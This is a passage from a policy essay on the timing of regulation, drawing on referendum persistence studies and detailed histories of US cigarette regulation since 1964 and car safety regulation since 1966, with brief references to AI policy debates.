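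Both percentages affect when it is best to adopt a rule. As in the worked example, waiting can be better even with only a 40 percent chance of adopting the rule later, and a 20 percent chance of repeal can cancel the gain from acting now. So even when decisions are very persistent, acting early is not always better. The percentages are only rough stand-ins for these chances, because they describe what was in force a century later and cover all kinds of policy, not just rules on products that proved harmful.

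A revised draft of the paper simulates policies with more than 55 percent support. The effect of passing them is about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually. Freitas-Groff also found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of laws in Congress and referendums abroad. But bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and tax measures behaved in much the same way. Where politicians can bargain over the details, delay may weaken a rule more often than it prevents it.

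The local votes on land preservation seem to show much less persistence, because losers often tried again and won. Using the same method on 1,640 of these votes, Gill and colleagues found that municipalities that had narrowly lost held 0.47 more votes within five years than narrow winners and passed 0.28 more. The margin also improved by about 11 points on the next attempt when the first vote had failed by less than ten points.

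But these figures also show that most places that narrowly lost had not reversed the result within five years. Their funding for land preservation never caught up with funding in the places that won. The data don't show whether a second vote concerned the same land, so some apparent reversals may have been new projects. The two studies' findings are more similar than they appear, since many of Freitas-Groff's losing policies also recovered early.

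Repeat votes make the long-run effect harder to measure. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that if places that reject a policy can vote on it again, a later comparison mixes the effects of several votes. Freitas-Groff used an existing method to separate them, which required the strong assumption that passing a policy has the same effect whether it passes on the first attempt or a later one. He estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points if its backers would otherwise never try again. A defeat therefore lasts much longer when nobody is ready to try again.

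### Entrenchment or fading attention

Freitas-Groff attributes his results to *salience*, meaning how much attention voters and politicians are paying to an issue, rather than to entrenched interests. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS profile of his dissertation research, describes a model based on "time-varying political interest". A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. The result may therefore last for generations, even if a few thousand votes could have changed it.

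Several of his findings fit this account. Persistence was lower for policies that had received more news coverage beforehand or that directly affected more people, as expected if continuing interest leads to new attempts. He found no sign that people changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built their own support over time. This counts against the ideas that voters discover they like a reform and that policies usually create constituencies to defend them. Persistence was also much the same across policy topics, although he had too few cases to examine, for example, pollution rules separately.

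His evidence is weaker for fast-growing industries. Neither side dominates a close referendum, so the sample leaves out proposals that an industry kept off the ballot or defeated easily. Most of the votes also took place outside legislatures, where Stigler expected organised producers to have their greatest advantage. And a policy can give a few firms a strong reason to defend it even if it fails to build public support.

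Researchers could use Coate and Morris's prediction to tell the explanations apart by comparing narrowly defeated rules that threatened large sunk investments with similar rules that did not. Among rules that get the same amount of attention, the first group should take longer to pass if entrenchment matters, while the size of the investments should make little difference if salience explains the delay.

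Another test is what happens when attention returns. Suppose a rule stalls for ten years and then passes within months of a scandal, at nearly full strength, although the industry has doubled in size. Fading interest would explain the delay better than industry power. Entrenchment is more likely if the rule fails again despite broad public support and heavy coverage, and the legislators who block it have close ties to the industry. Studies of tobacco donations and financial lobbying look for such ties in voting records, but companies also give money to politicians who already agree with them.

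The risk of waiting to regulate depends on which explanation is right. If attention is the main cause, a window may close within a year or two however small the industry is, but serious harm could open another. If entrenchment is the main cause, each year of growth makes the next window harder to use. The two can also work together, because voters lose interest while companies can keep paying lobbyists, so a growing industry may only need to hold out until public attention fades. Windows would then tend to close after attention fell, most often where companies had the most at stake, and a study that measured only one factor would overstate its effect.

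## Cigarettes in the United States since 1964

On 11 January 1964, US Surgeon General Luther Terry released an expert committee's report on smoking. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and adds substantially to the overall death rate. Federal officials had enough evidence to act from that day, but no federal agency had broad power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

### A warning that ruled out stronger ones

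The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule within a week. The final version, issued in June 1964, would have made every pack and every advertisement state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The rule was due to take effect on 1 January 1965, but Congress asked for a six-month delay and used the time to write its own law.

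Congress's *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required a milder warning, on packs only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." Section 5, "Preemption", prohibited requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements for labelled brands. The advertising provision was to expire in July 1969. The act therefore closed off stronger regulation in two ways, by adopting a weaker rule and by making the stronger one illegal.

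The historian Allan Brandt, interviewed by Friedman for History.com, calls these requirements "very weak" but also sees them as a sign that politics could restrain a powerful industry. According to the article, the industry's overall strategy against the agencies was preemption by Congress.

Congress did much the same when the advertising provisions were about to lapse. The Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the FTC proposed a warning that named cancer, heart disease, bronchitis and emphysema. Congress banned the commercials and slightly strengthened the pack warning. But it also extended the bar on other pack warnings indefinitely, stopped the FTC from acting on its proposal until July 1971, and barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. Even the broadcast ban helped the companies. Since 1967,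 stations that carried cigarette commercials also had to air anti-smoking messages, and most of these disappeared along with the commercials. Cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose for the next few years.

Meanwhile, Congress exempted tobacco from its new safety laws, including the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. An older law on hazardous substances had no such exemption, and the American Public Health Association asked the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to use it against cigarettes yielding more than 21 milligrams of tar. The commission said it lacked the power to do so, but a federal court disagreed in 1975. Congress removed the power in 1976, before the commission could use it. The Supreme Court later recounted the episode in the judgment reproduced in LSU Law's *Reading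 a case closely*.

### An industry that was already large

The tobacco industry was already powerful by 1964, so this history does not show that waiting after that year made it powerful. A 1938 federal farm law described tobacco marketing as one of the country's "greatest basic industries". The first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, after cigarettes had been a mass product for decades. Consumption per adult peaked in 1963, and about 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965. In the terms of the worked example, when the information arrived, the option to regulate already had a low chance of surviving if the product proved harmful.

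Some of the resistance did not depend on lobbying. Between 1963 and 1965, members of Congress introduced several bills to put smoking products under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anthony Celebrezze, the health secretary, advised against this. He said that, given the Surgeon General's findings, FDA regulation might outlaw cigarettes altogether, and that the country's experience with alcohol prohibition suggested the public would not accept a ban. Tens of millions of people smoked every day, and their dependence on cigarettes had largely closed off the option to regulate.

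Earlier attempts to regulate cigarettes had also failed. About 15 states banned cigarette sales between the 1890s and 1921, mostly on moral grounds, when few people smoked cigarettes and the medical evidence was thin. By 1927, none of those bans was still in force. A government that wanted to regulate cigarettes before the industry became strong would have needed a rule that could survive decades of growing demand without good evidence to justify it.

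### How earlier laws defeated the FDA

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA told Congress that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it changed its position and classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It then issued a rule aimed at young people, because 82 percent of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before age 18. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27, restricted vending machines and limited most print advertisements to black-and-white text. The proposed rule had drawn more than 700,000 public comments, a record for the agency.

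Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000) wrote for the majority that the FDA's governing statute allows a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so she reasoned that the agency would have to ban cigarettes if the statute covered them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. O'Connor concluded that the statute could not cover cigarettes.

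The FDA had tried to avoid having to ban cigarettes by arguing that a ban would itself be dangerous. The agency said addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal, the health system might be unable to treat them all, and a black market could supply more dangerous products. O'Connor accepted that these might be sensible considerations for public health policy, but held that the statute required the FDA to judge the safety of the product rather than the safety of removing it. Dependence on cigarettes had made a ban impractical, and under the majority's reading the agency could not adopt a milder remedy.

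In the second part of its judgment, the Court held that Congress had "effectively ratified" the FDA's position that it lacked jurisdiction over tobacco. The FDA had been telling Congress this each time it legislated on tobacco, and Congress had repeatedly kept agencies from making policy on smoking. O'Connor said that the Court was relying on the laws Congress had passed, not on its rejection of bills that would have empowered the FDA. Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters, thought that the statute's broad definition plainly covered nicotine, that the agency could choose a remedy short of a ban, and that the later tobacco laws did not settle the question either way.

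The 1965 act, which fixed the wording of the warning on cigarette packs, did not necessarily prevent the FDA from regulating cigarettes, as O'Connor acknowledged. But 35 years later it was part of the case for denying the agency any role. The FDA's long record of disclaiming authority also contributed, because it shaped the meaning of the later laws. An agency that puts off regulating and says it lacks the authority may therefore help make that claim legally correct.

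The industry's size also became part of the legal argument. O'Connor thought it "extremely unlikely" that the Congress of 1938 had meant to cover such an important industry without discussing it, and said that courts should use common sense about whether Congress would hand an agency a decision of such economic and political magnitude. The Court later developed this idea into the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of that significance. Existing powers are therefore a less reliable fallback than Rinehart's argument for waiting on AI suggests, because courts may read them more narrowly as the product becomes more important.

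### Donations and votes

Congress could have given the FDA the missing power at any time. Its best chance before the ruling was a 1998 bill sponsored by Senator John McCain that would have raised cigarette prices by $1.10 a pack and given the FDA authority over tobacco. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the bill died. The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that the 42 senators who voted to block it had received, on average, nearly four times as much tobacco money as the rest.

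The same group found a larger gap in the House in June 2000, when members voted on whether to cut off funds for the federal lawsuit against the tobacco companies. Members who voted to cut off the money had received an average of $9,712 from the industry's political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, compared with $1,750 for those who voted to keep it. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also reported that the House reversed the vote the next day. Past donations were the same for both votes, so publicity is a likelier reason for the reversal.

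*Where there's smoke there's money* (2004), by Douglas Luke and Melissa Krauss, used a statistical model to test whether tobacco donations predicted votes in Congress. It covered the votes of 527 members on 49 tobacco bills between 1997 and 2000, and the total each member received from the industry from 1993 to 2000. Members who had received more were more likely to vote with the industry. But because the totals include donations made after some of the votes, the study cannot show whether the donations influenced the votes or followed from them.

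The rival explanation is that companies give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (2017) attributes the industry's success in Congress more to members' pro-business views and dislike of regulation than to donations. It also finds that legislators from tobacco-growing areas were usually too few to protect even tobacco price supports. In Colorado, donations and votes seemed to influence each other. Legislators who had received more money supported tobacco control less often, and companies gave more to those who had helped them before.

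Both accounts can be right about the McCain bill. Ideology may explain nearly all of the 42 votes against it, but money would still have decided the result if it changed just three of them. Studies that estimate an average effect across hundreds of votes cannot show whether it did. Donations were also only part of the industry's spending. Tobacco companies spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill, and these could have influenced senators who never took a donation.

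### Manufactured doubt

The industry began contesting the science a decade before the Surgeon General's report. *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and a year later researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. In December 1953 the heads of the main tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed to respond with their own research. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet questioning the evidence to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that the companies' internal research had already linked smoking to health risks.

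The tactics that Casper and colleagues warn about in AI policy originated with the tobacco industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether they could mislead even rational policymakers. In the model, action A succeeds half the time and action B slightly more often, perhaps 55 percent of the time, but at first nobody knows that B is better. Scientists who think B is better test it on a number of cases in each round, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubting B, then listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist who passes on genuine results, but only those in which B did badly.

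A propagandist can find misleading results among honest studies. If each study has ten cases and B's true success rate is 55 percent, about 26 percent of studies will show B succeeding less than half the time. That share falls to 13 percent with 100 cases per study and to below 0.1 percent with 1,000. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse, although nobody had falsified or hidden a result.

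On average, each round multiplies a policymaker's belief in the truth by a factor above 1 for the scientists and a factor below 1 for the propagandist. If the product of these factors is below 1, belief in the truth keeps falling as long as the debate continues, so a long scientific dispute benefits the industry. Policymakers do better if they listen to more scientists and if researchers run a few large studies rather than many small ones.

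A propagandist can also fund research and publish only the results that help their case. With enough money to test 1,000 cases, they could run 1,000 single-case studies and publish the 450 or so failures, but one study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B and leave them nothing useful to publish. In another version of the model, journalists who report one result supporting each side slow policymakers' learning, even without intending to mislead.

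Weatherall and colleagues say that a model cannot establish that this happened with tobacco, and that smoking's place in American culture and the industry's political donations might have slowed regulation anyway. The policymakers in their model also never learn to distrust the propagandist. Doubt explains the years between 1953 and 1964 well, and it probably kept many people smoking after that. It explains less of what Congress did later, because the health effects were well known by the time Congress passed its tobacco laws. Legislators already had the Surgeon General's findings when they shielded cigarettes from the safety agencies in the 1970s.

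### Local rules, leaked documents and lawsuits

Preemption had blocked federal regulation, as well as state rules on cigarette advertising, but states and cities could still tax cigarettes and limit where people smoked. Berkeley, California, restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977, and hundreds of cities and counties had adopted some limit by the early 1990s. Evidence that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers helped by giving them a personal reason to organise. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level, so it had made state preemption its first priority. By the end of 1998, about 30 states had passed laws preempting some kind of local tobacco rule. Ride-hailing companies later used state preemption against city rules too.

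Local smoking ordinances could survive a challenge even in unpromising places. Opponents of an ordinance in Lubbock, Texas, forced a referendum, but 64 percent of voters backed the ordinance in May 2002. Statewide votes on taxes were harder to win. In 1994 the industry spent more than $5.5 million in Colorado and defeated a proposed cigarette tax increase of 50 cents a pack.

In 1994, evidence that the tobacco industry had kept secret for 30 years became public. It changed the national argument and soon helped prompt a new attempt at regulation. That April, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were printing internal papers that a former paralegal had copied from the files of Brown & Williamson. In one from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive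 and that the company was in the business of selling it. In its 1996 rule, the FDA drew on manufacturers' statements and research to argue that the manufacturers had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

The states opened another route through the courts. Smokers who sued had nearly always lost, often because juries thought they had accepted the risk. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and most other states followed. The companies' best defence was much weaker in these cases because the states were suing over their own spending and had not accepted the risk of smoking.

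In June 1997 the companies offered a national settlement in which they would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept some FDA regulation in return for protection against many future lawsuits. The settlement needed an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, lawmakers first drafted language giving the FDA authority over tobacco in bills to carry out the settlement. The McCain bill offered the companies less protection at a higher price, and they turned against it.

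In November 1998, 46 states settled directly with the four largest companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, close their main lobbying and research bodies, and publish millions of pages of documents. The settlement gave the FDA no authority over cigarettes. Cigarette prices rose by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, which probably did more to reduce smoking than the advertising limits. But the payments depend partly on cigarette sales, so the settlement gave the states a financial stake in the industry's survival. In 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, dozens of states asked for the bond to be reduced.

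The documents also supported the federal lawsuit whose funding the House had nearly cut. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) recount in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* that in 2006 a judge found that the companies had committed 145 acts of racketeering and would probably go on committing fraud. She ordered them to publish corrective statements, but appeals delayed publication until November 2017.

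### The 2009 act

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. The act gave the FDA power over ingredients, new products and marketing, banned cigarette flavours other than menthol and ordered the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rule. It also let states limit when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes, undoing part of the 1969 preemption.

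Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the act. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's leading brand, because limits on advertising and new products make it harder to take customers from the market leader. Philip Morris's support fits Stigler's theory that industries seek rules that benefit them. It also came with conditions. The act forbids the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and reserves those decisions for Congress. Congressional Research Service (2004) described an earlier bill with a similar limit, which would have left most existing products on sale.

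How much the delay weakened regulation depends on what the 2009 act is compared with. The act is much stronger than the 1996 rule or anything Congress considered in 1965, but it bars the FDA from banning cigarettes, which, on O'Connor's reading, ordinary drug law would have required for a product this dangerous. The FDA can still cut nicotine to a very low level, and it proposed doing so in January 2025.

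Lawsuits have held back even measures that Congress ordered, and the government and the companies are still in court over pack warnings more than 60 years after the FTC's proposal. The act required large picture warnings on packs, but a court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012. The agency issued 11 new warnings in 2020. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld a further delay in 2026 because the agency had probably exceeded its narrow authority to adjust the warnings Congress wrote.

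### Deaths, and what other measures achieved

Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that 8 million more would have died early if people had gone on smoking as they did before the Surgeon General's report. Tobacco control, including public information as well as taxes and smoking rules, therefore prevented almost a third of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Faster regulation would not have prevented all 17.7 million deaths, because many of those people had smoked for decades by 1964 and no politically possible rule would have made everyone stop.

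The share of adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent in 2009, and is now around 10 percent. About two-thirds of the decline so far came before the FDA had any general power over cigarettes. States could also act alone. In 1988 California voters added 25 cents to the tax on a pack and set aside part of the money for an anti-smoking campaign. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz estimated that the programme led to 33,300 fewer deaths from heart disease between 1989 and 1997 than earlier trends implied, and that its effect weakened after the state cut it back in 1992. Other causes could explain a departure from past trends, but the weaker results after the cuts make that less likely here.

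The federal deadlock therefore did not completely eliminate the option to regulate. The delay still mattered, because smoking-related disease often takes decades to appear and most smokers start young. Each year without effective limits on sales and marketing to teenagers, more people started smoking, and a later rule could prevent only some of the resulting deaths. In a press announcement, FDA (2026) said more than 25 million Americans still smoke and attributed one in five deaths to cigarettes.

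### E-cigarettes, a second test

E-cigarettes gave the government a chance to act while the industry was small. They reached the US market around 2007, and the FDA tried to block imports by treating them as unapproved drug-delivery devices. A federal appeals court stopped the agency in December 2010. Applying *Brown & Williamson*, the court held that nicotine products sold without medical claims were not drugs or devices. The FDA could instead regulate e-cigarettes under the 2009 act, but it first had to issue a rule extending the act to them.

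The FDA did not extend its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes until 2016. It did not need another vote in Congress to do so, and most e-cigarette companies were small in 2010, so industry power is a poor explanation for the start of the delay. Industry power better explains what happened near the end, when White House officials removed limits on flavoured products from the rule after heavy lobbying. The FDA then let products already on sale stay on the market and postponed the deadline for companies to apply for authorisation. The share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 27.5 percent in 2019. By then Altria, the parent of Philip Morris's US business, had paid $12.8 billion for a 35 percent stake in the leading brand, Juul.

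Late regulation of vaping still had some benefit. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, the FDA acted against many flavoured products, and the share of high-school students vaping had fallen to about 8 percent by 2024. The right rule is less obvious for vaping than it was for cigarettes, because vaping is less harmful than smoking and helps some smokers quit. A strict rule could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

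In May 2026 the FDA authorised the first e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco or menthol. The devices, from the company Glas, work only near the phone of a user who has proved their age. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that the fruit flavours had not proved significantly better than tobacco flavour at getting smokers to switch. The FDA did not require this extra benefit because it thought the age lock would keep young people away.

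In the same month, the agency said it would not prioritise enforcement against some unauthorised products whose applications are under review. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the policy did not go through the required public comment period, surprised senior staff and followed months of complaints about the FDA's commissioner from lobbyists close to the White House. Health groups and parents sued in July, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026).

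The companies are also winning in court. In August a federal appeals court held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which the agency had adopted without public comment and must now reconsider (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). The decision covers more than 1.2 million products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). The ruling concerns procedure, so the agency may be able to adopt the same standard again properly, but that would take time and political will.

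The maker of the flavoured e-cigarette brand Naked 100 has asked to help defend the May policy against the health groups. It argues that reversing the policy could push its products off the shelves, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. Coate and Morris's model predicts this kind of defence, since a firm that has built a business on a lenient policy has more to lose when it ends. Regulation by the states remains possible, as it was for cigarettes. In 2026 another appeals court refused to block North Carolina's limits on vape sales. Law360's *Split 4th Circ. Says NC Vape Sale Limits Pass Preemption Test* reports that the judges thought the industry unlikely to prove that federal law preempts the limits.

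## Car safety in 1966, a large industry regulated quickly

By 1965 American carmakers formed the largest industry in the private sector and were at least as entrenched as the tobacco companies. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) quotes a Senate report estimating that one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing vehicles. Yet Congress passed a strong safety law less than 18 months after a Senate subcommittee began hearings, and no member of either chamber voted against it. The harder fight was over the rules later made under the law, and it lasted into the 1990s.

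### Known dangers and little federal interest

The federal government set safety rules for trains, planes and ships but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Manufacturers blamed drivers and roads for crashes, and the states largely accepted this. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) records 38,091 road deaths in 1961 and 47,700 in 1964. Deaths per mile driven also rose, so heavier traffic explained only part of the increase.

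Researchers had known for years that a car's design affects who survives a crash. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory crashed cars in front of high-speed cameras. The insurer Liberty Mutual sponsored a 1953 report on the findings, described in The Henry Ford's *Automobile Crash Safety Research*. Much of the injury comes from the "second collision", when the people in a car hit its interior. A padded dashboard or a collapsible steering column can make that collision survivable even if the driver caused the crash.

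In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, and Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, each published an article arguing that manufacturers could already build much safer cars. On that evidence, Congress could reasonably have acted seven years earlier than it did. Industry power may explain part of the delay, but the public also showed little demand for safer cars. Ford advertised a car with extra safety features in 1956, and *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that it sold badly and that the industry then dropped safety from its advertising.

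Congress took a small step in 1964, when it passed a law requiring safety devices in cars that the federal government bought. In June 1965 the government's purchasing agency published a list of 17 items, including padded dashboards, safer door latches, dual brakes and impact-absorbing steering wheels. The law did not apply to cars sold to the public, but it gave Congress written standards to build on.

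### General Motors and Ralph Nader

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened his hearings on 22 March 1965, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. That November, Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the industry's designs, especially that of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. He wrote that the Corvair's rear end tended to break away, so that drivers lost control and the car rolled over.

General Motors already faced more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair. It hired a law firm, which paid a private detective $6,700 to investigate Nader. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* quotes the detective's instructions to look into Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life, "in fact all facets of his life". Agents approached almost 60 of his friends and relatives, pretending to be vetting him for a job. In February 1966 they followed him into a Senate office building, where guards made them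 leave.

On 22 March 1966 James Roche, the president of General Motors, appeared before Ribicoff's subcommittee on live national television. He said he had not known about the investigation and told the senators, "I want to apologize here and now." Nader's book, which had been selling steadily, became a bestseller. Within weeks Ribicoff was demanding the industry's internal notices about defects, and General Motors was preparing to hand over warnings that covered millions of cars.

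The scandal strengthened a bill already before Congress. President Johnson's version, introduced on 2 March, would have allowed but not required the government to set safety standards. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee made the standards mandatory despite the industry's opposition. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 on 24 June, and the House passed a stronger version by 371 to 0 on 17 August. The final text, which Johnson signed on 9 September, mostly followed the House version.

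The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to issue its first standards for new vehicles by 31 January 1967. It banned the sale of vehicles that did not meet them, let officials inspect factories, made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects and set fines for violations. Each standard had to be "practicable", meet the need for safety and be stated in "objective" terms. Courts later relied on this language to strike down standards.

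### Why size did not protect the industry

The timing fits the salience explanation for lasting policies, since the bill grew stronger just as public attention peaked. That attention would have achieved less without a ready proposal. Congress told the government to base the first standards on existing ones, and these came from the purchasing agency's list.

The remedy also let people keep their cars. Cigarettes were dangerous when used as intended, so a strict safety law threatened the product itself, whereas a collapsible steering column made driving safer without the driver having to do anything. It didn't make factories or dealerships worthless, and because every carmaker had to fit one, none would lose sales to a cheaper rival without one. In Coate and Morris's terms, the carmakers had less sunk investment at stake in 1966 than their size suggests. After the bill passed, a Ford vice-president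 who had spoken for the manufacturers at the hearings called it "constructive legislation".

The first standards were also undemanding. The agency created to run the programme, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later studied 18 life-saving technologies linked to its passenger-car standards. Manufacturers were already fitting 14 of them in at least half of new cars when the relevant standard took effect, and nine of those 14 were covered by the first set of standards. The 1966 votes therefore show that Congress could give an agency power over a huge industry, but they are weaker evidence of whether it could have imposed an expensive device that the industry did not want.

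The 1964 election, which gave the Democrats their largest House majority since 1936, may also have helped. But the bill had strong support in both parties, so a smaller majority would probably have passed it too.

### From standards to recalls

Congress expected NHTSA to make manufacturers develop safety features they would not have developed on their own. The power to oversee recalls of defective cars was almost an afterthought, because defects cause few crashes. In a later NHTSA survey, vehicle condition accounted for only 130 of 5,471 crashes.

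Mashaw and Harfst found that by the mid-1980s NHTSA had shifted its priority from setting safety standards to recalling defective vehicles. Companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was practicable, but when hardly any cars had the device, NHTSA could get that evidence only by requiring carmakers to install it. Recall cases were much easier to win because NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles, not why it had failed or that anyone had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

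The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes this account. In Senate testimony that Mashaw and Harfst quote, he said that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial body of rules and that recalls did not increase after its defeats in court. But by his own count, final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules achieved little. NHTSA's figures support them on this point. Seven standards from the early 1970s or earlier accounted for 97.5 percent of the lives that the agency credited its rules with saving in 2002.

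It is less clear that the carmakers' power caused the change. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst blame the legal environment rather than industry pressure. The list of cases partly supports them, because Chrysler was the only big carmaker to win one of the six. The other winners included tyre businesses, a truck maker and a parts supplier. But carmakers did use the courts and the rule-making process to delay regulation. One industry executive reportedly said that tying NHTSA up in "so many little things" kept it from reaching the big ones.

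### The dispute over automatic restraints

Chrysler's 1972 victory concerned Standard 208, potentially NHTSA's most valuable standard. It had required seat belts in new cars since 1967, but too few people wore them, so the government proposed *passive restraints*, which protect occupants without any action on their part. These could be airbags or door-mounted belts that close around the occupant automatically. The proposal went through about 60 official notices, and the table lists the main developments.

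| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | NHTSA sets a deadline of August 1975; a court rejects its test method |
| 1975 | NHTSA postpones the deadline by a year |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it, with a phase-in over model years 1982 to 1984 |
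| 1981 | The Reagan administration delays the requirement, then repeals it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the repeal |
| 1984 | The department issues a new standard, with a phase-in from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress orders NHTSA to require airbags |

The first setback came partly from the industry and partly from drivers. Until the 1975 deadline, manufacturers could fit an *ignition interlock*, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seat belts. Ford had pushed for this option, and NHTSA included it after Ford officials met President Nixon. The 1972 ruling left the interlock as the main way to comply, and most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models.

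Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock and complained to Congress in large numbers. Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned any standard that required or allowed them. It also gave itself a veto over future restraint standards that went beyond seat belts. Unlike the first standards, the interlock interfered with how people used their cars. In 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them too.

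Industry influence is easier to see in the 1981 repeal. Carmakers were losing sales and jobs, and Reagan had promised them relief from regulation. NHTSA instead justified the repeal by citing how the manufacturers planned to comply. It had expected them to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, mostly of a kind that people could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that the standard might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion.

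The insurance company State Farm and an insurers' association challenged the repeal. Insurers pay for many crash injuries, so the carmakers faced a well-funded opponent with a financial interest in the rule. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone before abandoning the standard, and five also rejected its reasoning on detachable belts.

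The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule more fully than not acting at all. Adopting a rule early can therefore protect it, even from a hostile administration. Many other NHTSA proposals were unfinished when Reagan took office and had no such protection.

The 1984 standard still let manufacturers choose automatic belts instead of airbags. John Dingell chaired the House committee responsible for car safety from 1981 to 1995. Ford had its headquarters in his district, and his wife had been a General Motors lobbyist. Over nine years, the Senate approved three packages of new safety requirements without opposition, and all three failed in the House. This is much better evidence of entrenchment than anything that happened in 1966. The 1991 law led to airbags in the front seats of all new cars from model year 1998.

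### What the delay cost

The phase-in of passive restraints began 11 years after the August 1975 deadline. Each year a safety device is delayed eventually adds about as many deaths as the device would prevent in a year once every car has it. In 1980 NHTSA expected passive restraints to save 9,000 lives a year. By that estimate, the delay would have led to about 99,000 additional deaths.

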